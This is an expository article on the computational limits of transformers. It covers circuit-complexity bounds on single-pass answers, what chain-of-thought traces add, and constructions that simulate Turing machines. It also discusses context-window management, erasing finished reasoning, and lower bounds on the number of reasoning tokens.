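One result from the autumn calls for some caution about unproved conjectures. The exponential-time hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard problem about meeting many constraints at once, needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Researchers had derived many other hardness results from it since 1999. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI disproved it in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. The complexity theorist Scott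 Aaronson lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% in response, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

Individual problems can also turn out to be less serial than they looked. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof from June that many processors working in parallel can very quickly pair up members of two groups when only some pairs are allowed, which had been an open question since the 1980s. Complete problems are safer examples, because they can belong to a lower complexity class only if every problem in their class does.

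### Finite inputs and deep models

All of these limits concern inputs that grow without bound, while a real model has dozens of layers and a finite context window. For any fixed input length, a shallow circuit can solve any problem if it is large enough to hold a table of the answers. These limits therefore do not show that a particular model must fail on a particular input.

A deep transformer could also solve large instances of some problems that transformers supposedly cannot handle in one pass. Tracking five objects through a sequence of rearrangements is complete for NC1, but combining the rearrangements in pairs takes 20 rounds for a million of them. If each round takes four layers, an 80-layer model could in principle track the objects through a million moves in one pass.

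This works because neighbouring rearrangements can be combined without knowing what came before them. For if-then rules, no known method shortens every case this way. If each of 500 rules needs the conclusion of the one before, the obvious procedure takes 500 rounds, and a model with 80 layers runs out of layers. Lookup tables help only with small inputs, since a table covering every 50-bit input has about 10¹⁵ entries. The theorem doesn't predict exactly where a model will fail, but it explains why adding a few layers helps little with such problems.

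### How many steps models manage in a direct answer

Current models fall well short of what their depth would allow. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how many steps a model can carry out in one turn, where each step retrieves an item and combines it with the result so far. When answering directly, Qwen3 32B, Gemma3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 all failed beyond six steps, despite ranging in size from 27 billion to about a trillion parameters. They managed significantly more steps with a chain of thought.

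*The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (2025) had models carry out an automaton's moves, which is the NC1 problem. Performance collapsed when a single turn contained two moves instead of one. The models did much better when they could reason in writing, because they recorded the state after the first move before making the second.

A limit of two or six steps probably exists because training has not taught the models an efficient way to chain such steps inside one pass. The TC0 bound cannot explain it, because dozens of layers have room for many more steps.

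Even these figures may overstate what a transformer can do in one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), which compares short answers with written reasoning, notes that capping the answer's length limits written steps but does not strictly limit the model to one pass, since each answer token takes its own pass. The comparison also leaves out models with a hidden reasoning phase, which would need a different experiment.

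Newer models are getting better at answering without written reasoning, though slowly. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measures how long a task can be, in the time a person would need, before a model that writes no reasoning succeeds only half the time. This length doubles roughly once a year. An earlier study by Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. The two trends diverge after GPT-4, and Redwood attributes most of the gains since then to written reasoning. The two studies use different tasks, and some of Redwood's questions test factual recall, so the growth rates are only roughly comparable.

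## What intermediate steps add: automata, circuits and Turing machines

Intermediate steps can take a transformer past the TC0 limit, and how far depends on how many it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal treat the number of written tokens as a resource, much as complexity theory treats time and memory. They write CoT(t) for the set of problems that some transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve by writing t tokens before its answer, where t can grow with the input length n. TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t, and SPACE(s) is the set it can solve with a number of tape cells proportional to s. Their central result bounds CoT(t) from both sides:

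TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n),

CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²), up to logarithmic factors.

A transformer that writes t intermediate tokens can do anything a Turing machine can do in t steps, but it cannot solve a problem that needs much more than t cells of memory (apart from the input) or much more than t² + n² steps, where n is the input length.

The two upper bounds come from simulating the transformer on a Turing machine. With an input of 1,000 tokens and a trace of 1,000, the transformer runs about 2,000 passes, and each pass compares the newest token with at most 2,000 others. That makes at most four million comparisons, or about (n + t)² in general, and each takes a little arithmetic on short numbers. To save memory instead of time, the machine stores only the t written tokens and recomputes everything else for each new one. A single pass needs only logarithmic memory, because TC0 lies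 inside L, so the written tokens take up nearly all the space.

### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial traces

The table applies the inclusions to traces of different lengths. The token counts leave out constant factors.

| Length of trace | Tokens for a 1,000-token input | What the transformer can solve | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | problems in TC0 | simulating every automaton, unless TC0 = NC1 |
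| proportional to log n | 10 | problems in TC0 | the same |
| proportional to n | 1,000 | any automaton, and anything a Turing machine does in linear time | problems that need much more than n² time, or more than linear memory |
| proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | also directed connectivity, by searching the graph | problems that need much more than n⁴ time |
| any polynomial in n | n³, n⁴ and so on | exactly the problems in P | everything outside P |

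The last row is exact because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so the gap between t and t² doesn't matter. It does matter for shorter traces. For instance, nobody knows whether a linear trace is enough to check sentences against every context-free grammar (a set of nested rewriting rules, like those that define most programming languages). If it were, the time bound would give a roughly n² algorithm for the task, faster than any known method. Connectivity may also need fewer than a million tokens, since that figure comes from one particular way of running the search.

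For logarithmic traces, Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that the problems transformers can solve are in L. Li and colleagues tightened this to TC0 by trying every possible trace at once. Suppose the trace is ten bits long, which gives 1,024 possible traces. A circuit can contain a copy of the transformer for every position of every possible trace, and check in parallel whether each token is the one the transformer would write. Exactly one trace passes all the checks, and the circuit outputs its answer. The depth barely changes and the size grows about a thousandfold. With 1,000 bits the circuit would need to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ traces, so the argument no longer works.

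A trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input length doesn't let the transformer solve any new class of problems, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem where such a trace would help. This result describes what happens as inputs get longer, so it doesn't rule out that ten tokens could help a real model. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 128,000, ten of them have about 10⁵¹ possible values. That still counts as polynomial in n, but no one could build a circuit that checks them all.

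For transformers with logarithmic precision, whether a linear trace adds power depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. That conjecture is far from proved. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers lack strong lower bounds even for majority circuits of depth three. For transformers with a fixed number of bits per number, the gain can be proved without a conjecture. Li and colleagues proved that these models stay inside AC0 when they take at most logarithmically many steps. AC0 provably excludes parity, which the same models can compute with a linear trace.

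### Simulating a Turing machine, one token per step

The proof that TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) constructs a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine in each pass. Copying out the whole tape after each step would take far too many tokens, so each token records only the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. A machine has a fixed number of states, symbols and directions, so a fixed vocabulary covers every combination. The token cannot also record the head's position, which can grow without limit, so the transformer recomputes it in every pass by adding up all the moves so far.

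On each pass, the model reads the current state from the newest token, adds up the head's moves to find its position, and uses attention to retrieve the symbol from the last token that wrote to that cell. A feedforward network then looks up the Turing machine's rule for that state and symbol, and the model writes the result as the next token.

A Turing machine can add one to a binary number by starting at the rightmost digit in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves left and stays in "carry". If it reads a 0, it writes 1, switches to a state called "return" and starts moving right. The first three steps on the input 1011 (11 in decimal) are as follows.

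| Step | State | Head's cell | Symbol found there | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | carry | 4 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 2 | carry | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 | carry, 0, left |
| 3 | carry | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 0 | return, 1, right |

The tape now holds 1100, binary for 12. That string appears nowhere in the trace, so a reader has to apply the three changes to the input to recover it.

In steps 1 to 3 the head visits a new cell each time, so every symbol it reads comes from the input. In step 4 it returns to cell 4 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 3, which it visited in step 2. The context now holds two symbols for cell 3, the 1 from the input and the 0 written in step 2, and the transformer must use the later one.

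Merrill and Sabharwal use the same idea as this simplified example, but their machines have a read-only tape for the input and separate tapes for writing, so the bookkeeping differs.

### The layer-norm hash

Finding the head is awkward because attention computes averages and the construction needs the sum of the head's moves. With positions measured from the starting cell, cell 3 is at −1. At step 4 the moves so far are −1, −1 and +1, which average −1/3. At step 2 there has been only one move, so the average is −1. The head is at cell 3 in both steps, but the averages differ, so comparing them directly would miss the match.

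Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers that shifts each vector so that its entries average zero and then rescales it to a fixed length. Its usual purpose is to make training faster. They apply it to a small vector made of two numbers and their negatives:

φ(x, y) = (x, y, −x, −y) / √(2x² + 2y²).

Here x is the average move and y is 1 divided by the number of moves. Another attention head computes y by averaging a value that is 1 at a single marked token and 0 everywhere else. In step 4 this gives (−1/3, 1/3, 1/3, −1/3) and in step 2 it gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), and both normalise to (−½, ½, ½, −½). Normalisation keeps only the vector's direction, which does not change when both numbers are divided by the same count. The result of this technique, called the layer-norm hash, therefore depends only on the cell.

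Attention can now compare cells. For cells q and k the dot product of the two hashes is

(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1)),

which equals 1 when q = k and is smaller otherwise. In step 4 the token from step 2 scores 1, the token from step 3 (at −2) scores 0.95, and the token from step 1 (at 0) scores 0.71.

When the tape head has visited a cell several times, several tokens score 1, and attention must select the most recent one. The construction therefore subtracts a penalty from each token's score, with smaller penalties for later tokens. Neighbouring cells near position h score about 1 − 1/(2h⁴), so the penalty at position i must stay below 1/(2i⁴) to keep a true match ahead of them. The model can build a suitable penalty by combining 1/i, 1/(i−1), 1/(i−2) and 1/(i−3). Attention also returns the hash of the token it selects. If that hash differs from the query hash, no earlier step visited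 the cell, and the machine reads a blank.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by having the model write the output of one circuit gate per token. Suppose the input bits are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, gate 3 computes NOT x₁, and gate 4 computes the AND of x₂ and gate 3. The vector that marks position 2 contains the instruction "next gate: NOT, input 1". The model fetches x₁ by attention, computes 1 and writes it at position 3. The vector for position 3 contains "next gate: AND, inputs 2 and 3", so the model fetches two 1s and writes 1, the circuit's output. Any circuit with T gates takes T tokens, regardless of its depth.

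The construction works with a fixed number of bits per number and ordinary softmax attention, but it stores the circuit itself in the position vectors. A circuit with a million gates needs a million vectors, each with a gate type and two addresses, and a longer input needs a new circuit and therefore a new set of vectors. Theorists call such a solution non-uniform because no single program covers all input lengths. With polynomially many tokens, transformers of this kind solve exactly P/poly, the problems with polynomial-size circuits that need not follow a common rule across input lengths. P/poly contains all of P. It also contains some problems that no program can solve, since a circuit for one input length can have an answer built in that nobody has a method for finding, so that part of the result has no practical use.

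When a transformer's vectors can grow polynomially, writing T tokens gives it exactly the power of a circuit with T + 1 gates, where each gate can compute any function in TC0. Each extra token therefore adds one more round of shallow parallel computation, and a model that writes no tokens is limited to TC0.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers, with vectors of 512 numbers and varying depth, on four tasks. One group learned to give only the answer, and another learned to write the steps. A third "hint" group learned to predict the same intermediate values at positions in the input, but never read them back. Training on written steps also gives a model more information about how to solve the task, which alone might explain a higher score, and the hint group controls for this.

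| Task | Written steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 7 | the running total | shallow hint models managed moderate lengths, and models with steps did much better on long inputs |
| Combining rearrangements of five objects | the arrangement so far | models without steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing, and only models with steps did well |
| Squaring a number repeatedly, modulo a prime below 1,000 | the result of each squaring | hard to learn without steps, and solvable by a single layer with them |
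| Evaluating a circuit | each gate's type, input values and output | models with steps did far better, above all the shallow ones |

The hint models always beat the models that learned only the answer, so the extra information helps. But they did much worse than the models with written steps, even on addition with long inputs, although transformers can add in parallel. This is good evidence that reading the steps back helps beyond what the extra information provides.

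The squaring task is weaker evidence than it appears. Cryptographers conjecture that no parallel method can speed up repeated squaring when the modulus is a product of two large primes. With a prime modulus p, a solver can reduce the exponent modulo p − 1 and skip most of the squarings, although the models without steps did not learn this shortcut. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not meet the conjecture's conditions.

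### Arithmetic, equations and dynamic programming

The Turing-machine and circuit results cover whole classes of problems, but their traces look nothing like the working a person would write. Feng and colleagues proved similar results for ordinary written mathematics. Besides the expressions that a five-layer transformer can simplify line by line, they studied systems of m linear equations in m unknowns. The written solution is Gaussian elimination, in which each step removes one variable from all the equations but one. A four-layer transformer using vectors whose length does not depend on m can write out this solution for any m. Both proofs use numbers modulo a prime, so every number is a single token and no rounding occurs.

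A transformer that answers directly cannot solve either task for all input lengths unless TC0 = NC1. The proof translates NC1-complete problems, such as evaluating a formula made of ANDs, ORs and NOTs, into arithmetic. If true is 1 and false is 0, "x AND y" becomes x × y and "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, and these two are enough to express OR. A shallow network that could evaluate every arithmetic expression could therefore evaluate every logical formula.

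The most general result concerns dynamic programming. A typical example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one word into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. The standard method fills in a table whose entry (j, k) is the cost for the first j letters of one word and the first k letters of the other. Each entry depends on at most three earlier ones, so two strings of 20 letters take 21 × 21 = 441 easy steps. Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed size can write out such a table and read off the answer for any problem where the table has polynomial size, each entry depends on a fixed number of earlier entries and input tokens, and the rule for combining them is simple. However, the model in this proof outputs each entry as a vector of numbers and reads it back directly, without choosing a token from a vocabulary, so the theorem is slightly further from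 real language models than the ones about arithmetic and equations.

These results were tested on four tasks, with a million training examples each. Three-layer models that wrote out the steps were nearly perfect on every task, while models with three to five layers that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. The models that wrote steps stayed above 95% accuracy on arithmetic even when 30% of the training examples had a missing step and a wrong token. One trained on expressions with up to 15 operations still did well on expressions with 16 to 18.

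These results fit the theory, but it does not explain all of them. The hardest equation task had only five unknowns, and the hardest arithmetic task had six operations. The theorems about direct answers do not rule out a five-layer model that handles six operations. At that size, the failures probably depend as much on which solutions training finds as on which solutions the network could express.

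### Turing-completeness with ordinary attention

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, given unlimited time and memory. Several groups had proved this for transformers with chains of thought, but Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that all the proofs they knew of relied on idealised attention, which puts its entire weight on the highest-scoring positions, instead of the softmax that real models use. Softmax makes the proof harder, as the layer-norm hash shows, because finding one cell among thousands means telling apart scores that are almost equal.

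Jiang and colleagues avoid the search by simulating a counter machine. Instead of a tape, it has a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero, and with enough counters it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. Each token the transformer writes names the rule that the machine has just applied. The transformer finds a counter's current value by counting how often each rule appears in the trace, which softmax attention does well, and adding up the changes.

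Their example is a machine that checks whether a string has an even number of a's. One rule subtracts 2 while the counter is above zero, and another accepts when the counter is exactly zero. With four a's, the model computes 4, then 4 − 2 = 2, then 4 − 4 = 0, and accepts. With five a's, it reaches −1, where no rule applies, and rejects.

Counting letters is enough for problems like this one, where order makes no difference, but not for recognising palindromes, which the basic construction provably cannot do. Jiang and colleagues therefore add relative positional encodings, which adjust each attention score according to the positions of the two tokens. They trained transformers from scratch to recognise primes, powers of two, exact division, greatest common divisors and products, on inputs of up to 100 symbols. On binary numbers of up to 300 symbols, the models with these encodings scored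 100% on all five tasks. Models without them scored between 64% and 95% at the training lengths and practically zero on longer inputs.

The proof's construction for general inputs is very inefficient, though. Before starting the counter machine, the transformer has to turn the input string into numbers. It does this by writing dummy tokens until the length of the whole text, written in binary, encodes the string. For a 20-letter input, this takes more than two million tokens. Simulating a tape with counters is also slow. The result settles what softmax transformers can compute with unlimited traces, but it doesn't affect the rows of the earlier table, which depend on the number of steps.

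### What the constructions assume

The upper bounds on CoT(t) hold for standard transformers with logarithmic precision. The construction that simulates a Turing machine in t tokens needs several further assumptions, which limit how far "polynomial steps give P" applies to a real model.

Merrill and Sabharwal use strict masking, where a token cannot attend even to itself. Without it, an attention head retrieving the most recent earlier visit to the current tape cell would match the current token instead. This restriction matters little, since later constructions work without it.

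The proof also relies on a non-standard form of normalisation. A standard layer normalises the whole vector at once, but the hash requires normalising four chosen numbers by themselves. The proof therefore uses projected pre-norm, which can select part of the vector before normalising it. Mainstream models lack this feature, so the theorem strictly applies to a slightly different architecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that the way theorists model normalisation can change the results drastically.

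Precision is a more serious problem. Neighbouring cells near position h differ in score by only about 1/(2h⁴), so telling them apart takes roughly 4 log₂ h bits. In 32-bit arithmetic, the scores of neighbouring cells round to the same value from about cell 65 onward. Real models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits. It has no number between 256 and 258, and Li and colleagues note that a model using it cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens.

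Idealised attention hides the same difficulty. A softmax model can imitate it if its weights multiply all the scores by a factor large enough to give the highest-scoring token nearly all the attention. For a text of 1,000 tokens and cells near position 1,000, that factor would need to be about 2 × 10¹³. Trained networks have far smaller weights.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, remove most of these assumptions. Their transformer uses softmax and restricts the values in its internal vectors to −1, 0 and 1. It stores positions in binary, so different positions give clearly different scores, and extra feedforward networks move drifted values back to the nearest of the three. At regular intervals the model also writes the head's position into the trace in binary, so it doesn't have to recover the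 position from a long average. It finds the last write to a cell by binary search, one step per layer. By their calculation, bfloat16 is precise enough for this up to contexts of around 10³⁸ tokens. However, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the machine's running time, so no single model covers inputs of every length.

Their comparison of the main constructions shows that each one has to let something grow.

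| Construction | Tokens for t machine steps | Attention | What grows with t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | about t | idealised | bits per number, as log t |
| Li and colleagues | about t log t | softmax | vector length, as log t, and the number of weights, slightly faster than t |
| Jiang and colleagues | exponential in t | softmax | bits per number, in proportion to t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | about t | softmax | layers and vector length, as log t |

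Brösamle and Eckstein also tested whether more precision or more layers help a real network. They trained small transformers to write out a standard search procedure for very hard Sudoku puzzles, with traces of up to 16,384 tokens. Models with six layers did badly on the longer traces. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, though it should have helped if precision were the bottleneck, as the layer-norm hash would suggest. Adding two more layers fixed the problem. This is one task and one family of small models, but it suggests that trained transformers do not keep track of long traces by computing ever more precise averages.

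## How much of the trace must stay in view

Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer writes one token per Turing-machine step and can attend to all of these tokens, so its context window has to grow with the running time. Few computations need that much storage. In complexity theory, a computation's time is the number of steps it takes, and its space is the number of tape cells it uses. A machine can overwrite the same cell many times, so a long computation may need very little space.

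### Counting to a million in a window of 21 tokens

Counting in binary from 0 to 1,048,575 takes over a million additions, but the current number always fits in 20 digits. A transformer can do the count with a window of 21 tokens if it uses the window as a circular tape.

The window holds the digits, lowest first, and a marker # that shows where the number begins. In each pass the model reads the oldest token in the window and writes an updated copy at the end. The window then slides forward one position, which drops the oldest token. Each token also records a state. In the state "carry", a 1 becomes 0 and the carry continues, while a 0 becomes 1 and the state changes to "copy". In the state "copy", digits stay as they are until the model reads the marker, which sets the state back to "carry". With three digits, adding one to 3 takes four tokens.

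| Window, oldest token first | State in the newest token | Token written |
|---|---|---|
| # 1 1 0 | copy | #, carry |
| 1 1 0 # | carry | 0, carry |
| 1 0 # 0 | carry | 0, carry |
| 0 # 0 0 | carry | 1, copy |

The window now holds # 0 0 1, which is 4 in binary with the lowest digit first. With 20 digits, each addition takes 21 tokens, so the full count takes about 22 million tokens. A model that kept its whole trace in view would need a window that long.

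### Window length and space are the same resource

The counter is a simple case of a construction in Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025). They start from the Post machine, an automaton whose only storage is a queue. At each step it removes the symbol at the front and may add symbols at the back. A Post machine can simulate any Turing machine by storing the tape as a loop. When the head moves right, the Post machine moves one symbol from the front of the queue to the back, but when the head moves left, it has to rotate the whole queue to bring the previous cell to the front.

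The transformer needs one layer with one attention head. It applies the machine's rules as Merrill and Sabharwal's transformer does, but its attention always fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window instead of searching for the last write to a cell. The number of weights and the bits per weight do not depend on input length. Only the positional encoding changes with window length, following an explicit formula, to keep attention on the oldest token.

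Li and Wang write WINDOW[s(n)] for the problems that such a constant-size transformer can solve with a window proportional to s(n) and any number of tokens. They prove that

WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)] whenever s(n) ≥ n.

The queue construction shows that a transformer with this window can solve every problem in SPACE[s(n)]. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in space proportional to s(n) by storing only the last s(n) tokens and recomputing each pass from them. The window has to hold the input, so s(n) must be at least n.

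With a polynomial window and no limit on tokens, a transformer can therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, those that need only polynomial memory however long they take. If the whole trace must fit in a polynomial window, the transformer can solve only the problems in P. Theorists believe PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

In principle, the window can be much shorter than the running time for every computation. Li and Wang cite a 2025 theorem by Ryan Williams that any t-step Turing machine computation can be simulated in about √(t log t) space. For a million steps, that is roughly 4,500 cells, ignoring constant factors. The simulation saves space by recomputing intermediate results, so it takes far more steps than the original.

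### The price in tokens

The queue construction can be very slow, because a single left move requires rotating the whole queue. Simulating t steps takes up to about t × s(n) tokens. A machine that uses 1,000 cells and runs for a million steps could need a billion tokens.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens per machine step to about s(n)^(1/k) with a window of s(n) + 1. The construction splits each tape into two stacks and spreads each stack over k levels of queues, each level much longer than the one before. The top of the stack, which the machine uses constantly, sits in the shortest queues.

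Suppose the machine uses a million cells and k is 3, so that the levels hold about 100, 10,000 and a million symbols. Moving symbols between the first two levels takes about 10,000 tokens and happens about once every 100 steps. Moving them between the last two takes about a million tokens and happens once every 10,000 steps. Each kind of move averages about 100 tokens per step, compared with up to a million for the single queue.

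More levels require more attention heads. Simulating a two-tape machine takes 12k heads across all layers. Large language models have thousands, and with 6,000 the exponent falls to 1/500, which makes s(n)^(1/500) less than 2 for any realistic amount of space, though the hidden constants may still be large. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) further reduces both the window and the token count by running several machine steps inside each token, which can bring the number of tokens per step down to a constant.

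### When the window cannot grow

In Li and Wang's theorem the window grows with the input, but a deployed model has a window of fixed length. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management* that proofs like these describe a family of models and do not establish that any single one is Turing-complete. They show that a fixed model's computing power depends heavily on what the surrounding software does when the window fills up.

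One common method is to replace older text with a summary, as coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI do. A window of fixed length has only finitely many possible contents, so a system that keeps only the window and its summaries is a finite automaton. However long it runs, it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are equal.

A different method keeps the full text outside the window as a queue. The model reads from the front and the software adds each new token at the back. This system can solve any problem that needs space proportional to the input's length, even if the model reads only two tokens at a time. If the model can also read from and write to an external memory, it can carry out any computation.

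The limit on summaries is high for current models. A window of a million tokens, at up to 17 bits each, can hold about two megabytes. The theorem does not rule out tasks that need less working storage than that and whose input fits in the window. A model may still fail to write summaries that keep the right information.

### Erasing finished work

Yang, Srebro and colleagues (2025), in *PENCIL*, trained small transformers to mark which parts of their reasoning could be deleted. The model writes one marker when it starts a sub-problem and another when it finishes the working, followed by the result and a closing marker. A program then deletes the working and the markers and leaves the result. Sub-problems can be nested, like function calls.

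One of their test problems was evaluating quantified Boolean formulas, statements such as "for every x there is a y such that exactly one of them is true". The solver tries both values of each variable. With ten variables there are up to 1,024 combinations, but at any moment the solver needs only its current choice for each variable and the results of the branches it has finished. Erasing cut the longest sequence from 151,661 tokens to 649, because each finished branch shrank to its result.

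The deletions greatly improved accuracy when the window was only 2,048 tokens. On satisfiability problems with ten variables, models that erased got all 100 test problems right, while models with an ordinary trace scored 50%, the same as guessing. On Einstein's puzzle, which asks who owns the fish given clues about five houses, a model with 25 million parameters scored 97% with erasing and 25% without. Yang and colleagues gave the ordinary traces the same markers, so the markers alone cannot explain the difference. But they generated the training traces by running a known algorithm that determined exactly what to erase, and most reasoning doesn't come with labels for what to erase.

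Yang and colleagues also proved that a transformer with this kind of deletion can use about t tokens and a window of about s to simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps in space s. This works because the model waits to summarize until the text is twice as long as its summary would be. If the machine's current state takes 500 tokens to write down, summarizing after every step would use 500 tokens per step, while waiting reduces this to about two.

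The main constructions compare as follows, leaving out constant factors.

| Construction | Window | Tokens for t machine steps | What else grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal, whole trace | n + t | t | bits per number, logarithmically |
| Li and Wang, one queue | s | t × s | nothing |
| Li and Wang, k levels of queues | s | t × s^(1/k) | nothing, for a fixed k |
| Yang and colleagues, erasing | s | t | bits per number, logarithmically |
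| Brösamle and Eckstein, summaries | s | t | layers and vector length, logarithmically |

Brösamle and Eckstein had models summarize their Sudoku search after every 512 tokens and continue from the summary alone. A 12-layer model, trained only on puzzles that need at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly sampled test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which took between one and nine million tokens each. The search needs the same amount of storage for easy and hard puzzles, so each segment of a nine-million-token solution looks much like the segments the model saw in training.

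### Dropping old reasoning in language models

For ordinary reasoning in words, no algorithm specifies what the model needs to keep. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) deleted everything except the question and roughly the last 4,000 tokens whenever the model's context reached about 8,000 tokens. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model under this rule, so that it could learn to restate, before each deletion, whatever it would need afterward.

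With 24,000 reasoning tokens in total, this model matched or beat one trained with its whole trace in view on competition mathematics problems. It also kept improving when allowed up to 128,000 tokens, while the other model levelled off near its training limit. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training this way on very long traces would take about a quarter of the computing time that full-trace training needs.

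Larger models could work this way with no extra training. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B solved 161 problems from a set of doctoral-level science questions with a window of 16,000 tokens, and 159 with the full trace. Qwen3 30B solved 138 either way. This suggests that reasoning models already restate important results often enough to keep them in the recent text. With a window of 8,000 tokens, both models solved fewer problems than with the full trace.

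Other methods choose what to delete by content instead of by age. In *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*, Jin (2026) trained a model to label each reasoning step with one of a fixed number of registers. When the model reuses a register, the system deletes the step that previously held it. With three registers, at most three steps remain in the KV cache at once. This roughly halved the cache and gave slightly better accuracy on AIME, a US high-school mathematics competition, than keeping every step. In *Accordion-Thinking* (2026), the model ends each step with a summary and the system discards the detailed reasoning. *Free()* (2026) describes a separately trained module that picks redundant passages to delete. The model then continues from the shortened text.

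### When a later step needs a deleted result

Aghajohari and colleagues chose crosswords as a hard case for deletion because the solver needs all the words found so far. On 7×7 puzzles, the larger models did about as well with deletion as without it. On 14×14 puzzles they did worse with deletion because the filled grid could take more room than the text they carried forward.

Summaries can also omit a conclusion that the model needs later. Once the working is gone, the model cannot look up that conclusion or trace a wrong result to its source.

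A model can sometimes recompute what it has lost, but this can take an enormous amount of computation. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so computing the 30th takes 29 additions if earlier results are available. A recursive procedure that discards each result after using it once makes about 2.7 million calls, although it never holds more than about 30 unfinished calls at a time.

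Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, measured this extra work on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Different choices of early items often leave the same remaining capacity, so the same sub-problem comes up repeatedly. PENCIL's rule erases the first solution, so the model has to work it out again. Sung and colleagues kept PENCIL's deletions but let the model save results in an external table and read them back.

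With ten items, a model of about three million parameters scored 91.8% when it could use the table. The same kind of model, trained on the same traces but without access to the table, scored 63.8%, because it had to predict the stored values itself. Using the table also took about half as long to generate solutions as PENCIL's ordinary recursive traces. For fewer than seven items, PENCIL was faster, because the table's reads and writes took longer than the repeated work they saved. On a shortest-path problem, where the standard method never solves the same sub-problem twice, the table tripled the generation time.

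## How many reasoning tokens a problem requires

Erasing finished work shortens the text a model keeps in view, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model has to write. The token complexity of a problem is the smallest number of intermediate tokens that suffices to solve it, as a function of the input's length. Each forward pass does a limited amount of work, so if the work grows with the input and the number of tokens does not, some pass eventually has to do more than it can.

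Complexity classes only loosely constrain the minimum number of tokens a given problem requires. Traces that grow as log n add no new class of problems, and traces of n tokens are enough for any automaton, but for an input of a million tokens, the minimum could still be anywhere between 20 and a million. In principle, running time gives a lower bound. In about t² + n² steps, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that writes t tokens, so a problem that needs n³ steps needs at least about n^1.5 tokens. However, as Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, almost nobody has proved that a particular problem needs much more than n steps, and a bound of n steps gives no lower bound on tokens. Researchers have therefore obtained lower bounds for specific problems by assuming stricter limits on a single pass.

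### One pass per pointer

Pointer chasing is the simplest case. The input is a list of n numbers, and each number gives the position to read next. In the list 3, 5, 2, 1, 4, position 1 holds 3, position 3 holds 2, and position 2 holds 5. Starting from position 1, a model can write 3, 2, 5 and reach the answer in three passes.

*Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025) proves that a one-layer transformer needs exactly t reasoning steps to follow t pointers if each attention head reads only the position with the highest score. Extra heads do not reduce this number once the list is long enough. The same kind of transformer needs exactly k steps to find the k-th 1 in a string of bits.

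Their proof for one head treats the passes as a guessing game. A player who cannot see the input asks questions such as "is the first number 1?" and "is the first number 2?", and only yes answers count. Each pass corresponds to one yes, because a head can rank every possible pair of position and value in advance and return the highest-ranked pair that occurs in the input. The minimum number of passes therefore equals the minimum number of yes answers that suffices for every input. This exact count applies only to one-layer models, since a deeper model could follow several pointers in one pass.

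### Heads that read a single position

In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues keep this simplified attention but allow any fixed number of layers and heads. They prove lower bounds on the number of reasoning tokens for four problems and give traces whose lengths match those bounds exactly or nearly, ignoring constant factors.

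| Problem | Tokens required | Known trace |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n, the running parities |
| Middle digit of the product of two n-digit binary numbers | n | n log n, which gives the whole product |
| Median of n numbers | n | n, the lower half of the list in order |
| Whether a path connects two nodes, in a graph with E edges, V nodes and no cycles | E log V | E log V, a search outward from the start |

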